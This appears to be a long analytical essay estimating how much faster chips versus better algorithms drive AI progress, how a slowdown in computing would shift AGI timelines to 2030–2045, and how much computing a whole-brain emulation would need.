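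If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after GPT-4, leading models would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Most of Anthropic's leading models used less than a fortieth of that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure for Anthropic's models includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

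The statement doesn't cover every model, though. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that Anthropic's largest models may have used more computing. One of them, Mythos, was priced about five times as high as before, which suggests it was about five times as large, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic also thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Other companies may therefore have used more computing for similar results.

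Training compute grew by a factor of 1.6 a year if the largest models reached 10^26 FLOP a little over three years after GPT-4, and by a factor of 2.7 a year if they reached 5 × 10^26. The table shows how slower growth changes the share of progress due to faster chips.

| Growth in training compute per year | Chips' share of that growth | Share of all progress, algorithms 3-fold | Share of all progress, algorithms 6-fold |
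|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 21% | 13% | 10% |
| 2.7-fold | 35% | 16% | 12% |
| 1.6-fold | 73% | 22% | 15% |

The last two columns probably overstate the chips' share when compute grows slowly. They hold algorithmic progress fixed, but researchers calculate that progress from the gains in ability left after subtracting the effect of computing. If models used less computing than previously thought, algorithms must have contributed more.

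Ho and colleagues' ability scale avoids this problem. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on it. At k = 0.168, a 41% yearly improvement in chips adds 0.168 × ln 1.41 = 0.058 units, about a tenth of that gain. The lowest and highest k from the three families give shares of 7% and 13%. This calculation doesn't depend on estimates of Anthropic's or OpenAI's computing use, because k comes from models whose training compute Meta has published. If training compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 16-fold a year to produce the same gains in ability.

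Data on pretraining support Kaplan's claim. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in that time came from later stages of training.

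Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an ability index that Epoch AI calculates by the method of Ho and colleagues. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text. The larger GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored below o1 and o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss. But reinforcement learning also takes computing power, so the gains didn't come from better methods alone.

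### What a given ability costs to run

Prices for using AI models give another way to separate the effect of faster chips from that of better algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

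Part of that fall came from sellers accepting lower profit margins. To separate out this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition already keeps margins on those low. They divided the price decline for these models by the improvement in hardware, which Epoch AI then estimated at around 30% a year. This left an improvement of about threefold a year from algorithms. These numbers give the following shares.

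| Cause | Share of a 5-fold fall in cost | Share of a 10-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 68% | 48% |
| Chips | 16% | 11% |
| Competition and other causes | 15% | 41% |

The chips' share is close to their share for training, but both calculations rely on similar figures for hardware prices, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

These costs fell for abilities that earlier models already had. The cost of running the most capable models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on the science test was associated with higher spending on running the models. The association was much weaker for mathematics and programming.

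### Do better algorithms depend on more computing?

Carl Shulman argued that faster hardware leads to better software. If he is right, faster hardware causes some of what these calculations count as algorithmic progress. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

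pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and R is the computing used for experiments. Doubling only the computing makes progress 37% faster, and doubling only the labour makes it 46% faster.

Tadepalli was responding to a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI doing research. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more computing, which would cut AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. He infers this from Anthropic's incentives, however, not from figures for the computing it used. On the other hand, the AI systems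 doing research run on chips, so part of the labour in his formula also depends on computing.

Some algorithms also work well only with a lot of computing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Without larger computers, the method would have been of little use. Davidson thinks this effect barely distorts companies' own measurements, because companies probably compare methods every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. The effect could matter more for the sixfold estimate, which covers several years and assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

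OpenAI's recent progress also fits the view that computing matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to early 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes its progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. This explanation doesn't separate the contribution of computing from that of research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

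The arrival of reasoning models is the best evidence that algorithms are an independent cause of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. They depended on a new way of using computers, and chips did not suddenly improve when they arrived. But they also use much more computing to answer a question, so they don't completely separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster chips.

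Greenblatt's formula allows a rough estimate of how much chips also contribute through better algorithms. Suppose that computing for experiments causes 45% of algorithmic progress, and that better chips supply 36% of the growth in that computing, the same share as for the world's total stock of computing. Chips then cause 0.45 × 0.36 = 16% of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, adding this to chips' direct contribution raises their share of all progress to 19%, whether algorithms improve threefold or sixfold a year.

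The estimate is highest if algorithms improve only because computing grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model with a similar assumption. Faster chips' share of all progress would then equal their share of the growth in computing, which is 21% if training compute grows fivefold a year, or 36% if we use the growth of the world's chip stock instead.

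Even a small yearly contribution from chips adds up. If the computing a dollar buys grows 41% a year, it grows 31-fold in ten years, so a training run that costs $100 million today would have cost $3.1 billion a decade ago. Few companies could have paid that. Without cheaper chips, AI companies would probably have trained smaller models and run fewer experiments.

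## Would slower growth in computing put AGI by 2030 to 2045 out of reach?

Slower improvement in chips alone would hardly change the odds of AGI by 2030, because companies can still multiply what they spend on computing. That spending will probably reach a limit around 2030, and computing could then grow only about as fast as chips improve. How long this would delay AGI depends on whether finding better algorithms takes ever more computing or AI can find them using existing chips.

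### When spending stops multiplying

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI is growing 2.6-fold a year. If speed per dollar rises 41% a year, spending on chips must be growing 1.84-fold a year (2.6 / 1.41). Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, has so far grown faster than that. According to Todd, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. He estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year. But if a company with $100 billion in revenue kept growing at that rate, its revenue would equal the world's economic output within about three years.

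A variant of the waiting-time formula gives the date when spending growth has to end:

t = ln( limit / present spending ) / ln 1.84

Suppose that companies now spend $600 billion a year on AI data centres, and that they can spend at most 2% to 5% of world output, or $2.4 trillion to $6 trillion. Spending would then reach the limit between early 2029 and late 2030. Both inputs are assumptions, but changing them doesn't move the date much. If present spending is twice as high, for example, it would reach the limit about a year sooner.

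Borrowing already pays for part of the growth in computing. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England warned that this debt adds to the risks in the financial system, so lenders may stop lending before companies reach any limit set by the size of the economy.

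Chip supply could slow growth even sooner. AI and other high-performance chips already bring in about two-thirds of TSMC's revenue. If those sales grew 1.84-fold a year while total revenue kept growing at this year's expected 44%, they would make up all of it by early 2028. After that, AI companies could no longer take capacity from makers of phones and other products. Computing for AI would then grow about twofold a year (1.44 × 1.41) unless TSMC expanded faster or its rivals supplied more.

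Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing because chips become about 40% more efficient each year. Even so, if computing grows 2.6-fold a year, power demand grows 1.86-fold a year, or 22-fold over five years. If Colossus 2's computing capacity came from 1.5 million H100s, the chips alone would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre that needed 22 times as much power would require over 20 such reactors.

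Once spending on computing grows only as fast as the economy, perhaps 3% a year, the amount of computing companies can buy will grow about 45% a year. Even forecasters who expect AGI very soon foresee some slowdown. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, before accounting for any research done by AI.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

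The best-known model of such a slowdown uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

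GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

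An AI with a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, would not be AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to specify. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. And many employers need a success rate far above 50%.

Nobody knows how long a time horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an "Automated Coder", their term for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. An earlier version of their model did use time horizons, and METR noted that one assumption, about how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets, could move the Automated Coder's arrival anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

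### A model in which progress follows computing

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing used for experiments. In the first equation, ability depends on effective compute, and in the second, better algorithms come from experiments. If β is above zero, a constant amount of experimental computing produces ever smaller percentage gains in algorithmic efficiency, as in the chip research Bloom and colleagues studied.

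In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies increase training and experimental computing together, the two equations combine into one:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computing

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's computing and the time horizon of its AI models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. By this model, if OpenAI's computing grew only 41% a year, the time horizon would double every two years instead of every seven months.

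Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share training methods, so differences in ability should come from computing. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks and estimated other time horizons from standard benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its computing between size and training text. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

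This only weakly supports the model. Two families are a small sample, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. A constant γ would also fit theories in which algorithms improve without more experiments, so the test provides little evidence about the second equation.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, under which its computing grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. They project that models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the historical trend continues. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because models reach that success rate later and more of the remaining progress happens after growth slows.

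The forecast assumes that speed per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the whole delay comes from slower spending. Slower improvement in speed per dollar would lengthen the delay, as would diminishing returns to computing. When the researchers let γ fall as models grow, which fits their data slightly better, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

### What happened in 2026

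Measured time horizons soon moved ahead of the trend. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released in February, already reached about 12 hours.

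A 12-hour horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach one month. It would get there years before 2033, in spring 2028 at one doubling every seven months or in May 2027 at the more recent rate of one every four.

But the 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) noted in January that its tests contained few tasks the newest models could not do, and by May it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

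The time-horizon scale may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth was probably easy for this reason, but models in 2026 were well past that range.

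None of this tests the forecast delay directly, because the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins only around 2028, but it does raise doubts about the link between progress and computing. One explanation that preserves the link is that developers were rapidly increasing the share of computing they used for reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis published on LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending and could no longer expand as fast.

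### Can AI speed up research on existing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues rule out another explanation by assuming that only computing limits research. In their model, adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, makes no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

An appendix adds research labour to the model. With the values they cite for OpenAI, the equation becomes

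growth in time horizon = γ × (1.31 × growth in computing + 0.64 × growth in labour)

where growth is measured on a log scale. If the growth of computing fell from about 3.3-fold a year to the chip trend of 1.41-fold, labour would have to grow about ninefold a year to make up for it. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold, so only AI could supply that much.

More efficient algorithms do provide more AI labour, because a company can run more copies of a model on the same chips. With the same values, if doubling efficiency only doubles the labour, each round of improvement is slower than the last, because 0.64 is less than 1. Progress on a fixed number of chips would accelerate only if each doubling of efficiency roughly tripled AI labour. That is possible, since a better algorithm can make each copy more capable as well as allow more copies to run, but nobody has measured this well.

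The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that the company's progress has about doubled in speed. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Scores on Anthropic's ability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

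The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next year, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

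The size of the effect is much less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times with other methods of analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Toby Ord also gets 1.4, by treating part of the rise as a one-time gain from a much larger training run. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at its guess that AI causes 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it was hard to tell how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

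Estimates of researchers' productivity vary even more. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that much extra labour would make software progress 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), which is more than METR found. The employees probably overestimate their gains, although some of the benefit may not have reached finished models yet. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree. By the same formula, a 2.6-fold gain in labour would be enough to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

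These results concern well-specified tasks, and ordinary research is messier. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often agents complete its own research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve through each month's two results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These horizons are far below METR's, but they doubled every five months, a pace similar to METR's. The same curves give an 80% horizon of only 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These numbers are rough, especially at 80%, because they lie well outside the range of task lengths. But they fit Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reliability on real work is improving much more slowly than popular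 forecasts imply.

AI labour also uses chips. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing. So researchers value the agents, but would typically rather lose them than most of their computing.

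The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against the strict assumption that only computing limits research. It doesn't show that progress could keep accelerating if computing stopped growing, because AI companies' computing power grew in every month for which anyone measured a speed-up.

### What AI does now, and when forecasters expect AGI

AI systems now write software, run experiments and find security flaws with little help. They have begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. They do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

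The boldest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that studies when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than AGI requires.

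Their main evidence was METR's report. Less than three months earlier, the speed-up they now infer from it had under a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model. The group's earlier forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

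Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon, though both work for a company that sells AI. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, thinks it will take two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He has used that term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

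The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). His median date for full automation, a more demanding standard than AGI, is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

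### Deliberate pauses

Companies may also slow down on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making AI act as its developers intend).

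In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and other companies have not stopped. A long industry-wide pause, which the group supports, could matter much more than any likely change in chips before 2030.

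### What slower chips would change by 2030, 2035 and 2045

To isolate the effect of chips, suppose AGI would arrive on a certain date if speed per dollar kept doubling every two years. The table shows how much later AGI would arrive if speed per dollar followed the middle path instead, doubling every three years until 2045 and every ten years after that. In this calculation, spending grows by a factor of 1.84 a year until the end of 2030 and then stays constant.

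| AGI date with a two-year doubling | Delay if algorithms still improve 3-fold a year | Delay if progress depends only on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Start of 2035 | 8 months | 4 years |
| Start of 2045 | under 2 years | 30 years |

Slower progress in chips would hardly affect whether AGI arrives by 2030. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, a dollar would buy 2.8 times as much computing after three years, compared with twice as much on the middle path. Companies could make up the difference with about seven months of spending growth at the current rate. Whether AGI arrives by 2030 depends mostly on algorithms and on how much AI speeds up research.

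Chips matter more for a 2035 forecast because spending will probably have stopped multiplying by then. AGI due in 2035 would arrive by 2039 at the latest on the middle path, or by 2043 on the low path, where doubling takes four years. Both dates fall within the 2030 to 2045 window. The delay is probably closer to eight months than to four years, since AI progress sped up in 2026 without faster growth in training compute.

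Whether slower growth in computing would delay AGI past 2045 depends almost entirely on algorithms. If they keep improving threefold a year, slower chips would delay AGI by less than two years. If only computing matters, an AGI due in 2045 would slip to 2075, and one due in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, would slip to 2050. A hardware slowdown could therefore put AGI by 2045 out of reach only if AGI is still far off in the 2030s and better algorithms can't make up for the lost computing power.

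## How much computing would a whole-brain emulation need, and when could someone afford it?

The computing an emulation needs depends mainly on how much of the brain's detail it must include. If a network of simple firing neurons is enough, the chips to run a human brain at normal speed would have cost about $11 million at the end of 2025. A model of the electrical behaviour inside each neuron would take about 10,000 times as much computing. A $1 billion budget might buy that much in the late 2030s, or not until the 2090s if chips improve slowly. A model that also includes the cells' chemistry will probably stay unaffordable throughout this century.

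### What each level of detail adds

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. The simplest spiking model tracks one number for each neuron, its voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it drifts back towards its resting value. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Simulating this "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron takes only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of activity, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

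Real neurons have long branches, and the voltage can differ from one branch to another. Electrical models therefore divide each neuron into short sections called compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculate the currents through the cell's membrane. Solving the standard equations, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Chemical models also track the concentrations of many substances in each compartment.

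Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the total by multiplying the number of parts, the operations needed to update each part, and the number of updates per second.

| Level of detail | Parts to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Computing needed | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 8 petabytes |
| Electrical behaviour | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 FLOP/s | 10 petabytes |
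| Chemistry | 10^16 compartments with 100 substances each | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 FLOP/s | 1,000 petabytes |

Two of these totals are questionable. The numbers for spiking neurons multiply to 10^19. The total of 10^18 would be right only for 10^14 connections, the number used in recent simulations. For the electrical level, the report lists 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, but then multiplies that by 10,000 updates a second. A second has 1,000 milliseconds, so the listed figure leads to 10^21. Both totals are uncertain by at least a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings.

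Greater detail quickly becomes hopeless. Tracking proteins as well would take 10^26 FLOP/s, and tracking every molecule would take 10^43.

Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, thought that spiking neurons were the minimum for capturing one person's brain, but that a full emulation would probably need the chemistry. Others thought an individual's brain needed at least the electrical level. Two participants suggested that the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of proteins, but later ones could leave most of this out once researchers had learned what mattered. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirement "radically uncertain".

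Simulating a body and its surroundings would add very little to the computing needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, which is less than the peak speed of one H100.

### Have the 2008 dates held up?

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two sets of dates for when their $1 million budget would buy enough computing. One set assumed that price-performance would improve at the rate of ordinary computers, and the other at the faster rate of supercomputers.

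The supercomputer dates contain a mistake. The report's formula gives those dates for a machine costing about $100 million. For a $1 million machine, each date would be about seven years later.

| Level of detail | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Supercomputers, as printed (really $100 million) | Supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
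| Electrical behaviour | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Chemistry | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

Only the first row can be checked yet. In 2019 a V100 cost roughly $10,000 and did about 10^14 16-bit operations per second, so $100 million bought about 10^18 operations per second, which was on schedule. But traditional supercomputers, which use 64-bit numbers, fell well behind schedule. El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. At that price, 10^18 FLOP/s still cost about $350 million.

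A budget of $1 million does not yet buy enough computing for the spiking level either. At the end of 2025 it bought 9 × 10^16 16-bit FLOP/s, one-eleventh of what that level needs. If price-performance doubles every two to three years, $1 million will be enough between 2033 and 2036. For 16-bit arithmetic, the recalculated date of 2026 was therefore too early, and 2042 is probably too late.

### Fewer compartments would make a huge difference

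Sandberg and Bostrom's electrical model has 10^15 compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues considered a version with only five per neuron, because two to five may be enough to show how a neuron's branches and cell body affect each other. With 86 billion neurons, that makes 4.3 × 10^11 compartments. At 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, the neurons would need about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the synapses would add to this.

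Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a single modern GPU could run a fruit fly's brain and that a mouse's would need a small cluster. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but no larger than xAI's Colossus, which started with 100,000 H100 GPUs and a theoretical peak of 10^20 16-bit FLOP/s.

They also estimated that each neuron in a mouse model takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons took up the same amount, a model of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold such a model.

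But these estimates cover only running a finished model. Fitting it to experimental data could take much more computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much. Their models also leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. Some experts think faithful models would need hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would proportionally increase the computing needed to simulate the neurons.

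Programs can save computing by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so this "event-driven" method can cut the total by a factor of 100 or more. Some chips are designed to work this way. Intel's 2024 Hala Point system, which uses such chips, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and nearly 800 to match the number of synapses. The method is less useful for compartments, because their voltages change continuously.

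### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. The table shows four simulations on that scale and a much more detailed one of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.2 million times slower than real time |
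| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer | 578 times slower |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 times slower |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine | not reported |

None of these is an emulation. To build the Digital Twin Brain, for example, Lu and colleagues used brain scans with a resolution of 3 mm to estimate the probability that one small region connects to another, and their program then chose individual connections at random. They adjusted the model until its overall activity resembled a person's brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Many different sets of connections could produce that result, and a person's memories presumably depend on the particular set.

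The most recent of these simulations is *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It also uses integrate-and-fire neurons and random connections based on scans, and its synapses never change. To save memory, the program can regenerate a neuron's connections each time it fires instead of storing them. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. Izhikevich used the same method in 2005, and Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that it is unsuitable for emulation. A real person's connections can't be regenerated from a formula, so the computer has to store them.

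CerebroSim also used only about 1% of its hardware's peak speed, running at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s out of a possible 2.2 × 10^18. For each spike, the computer has to look up synapses scattered across its memory, and it does very little arithmetic on each. Messages between processors averaged only 357 bytes, which would use about 4% of a network link's capacity. If other programs also reach only 1% of peak speed, doing 10^18 operations per second would take chips costing $1.1 billion instead of $11 million. Event-driven programs need fewer operations than that, though, which offsets some of the added cost.

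The mouse simulation is the best test of the electrical level. It has fewer than 10 million neurons, but it models each as a tree of interacting compartments (Liarokapis 2025, *Simulation of How Brain Works*). It covers 86 connected regions (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). It leaves out learning, detailed sensory input, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons (*Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*).

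The simulation's speed allows a rough check of the roadmap's 10^22. Feng and colleagues report that it ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. To match a living mouse, it would have to run 32 times faster, which would take 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A human brain has about 3,800 times as many synapses and 9,000 times as many neurons, so scaling up by those ratios gives 1 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is close to the corrected figure for the electrical level.

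But the simulation used only about 2% of Fugaku's peak speed. A human version with the same efficiency would need a peak of 5 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP/s, five to ten times the roadmap's figure. Buyers pay for a chip's peak speed, so this is the more realistic requirement until the programs use the hardware more efficiently.

In 2006 the largest detailed simulation had 22 million neurons with six compartments each and 11 billion synapses, and it took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. Measured by synapses multiplied by speed, the mouse simulation did about 440 times as much work per second 19 years later, a doubling every 2.2 years. Simulating a human brain in real time would require another 17 doublings, which would take until about 2062 at that pace. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in detail, and it assumes that the largest computers keep getting bigger as well as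 better.

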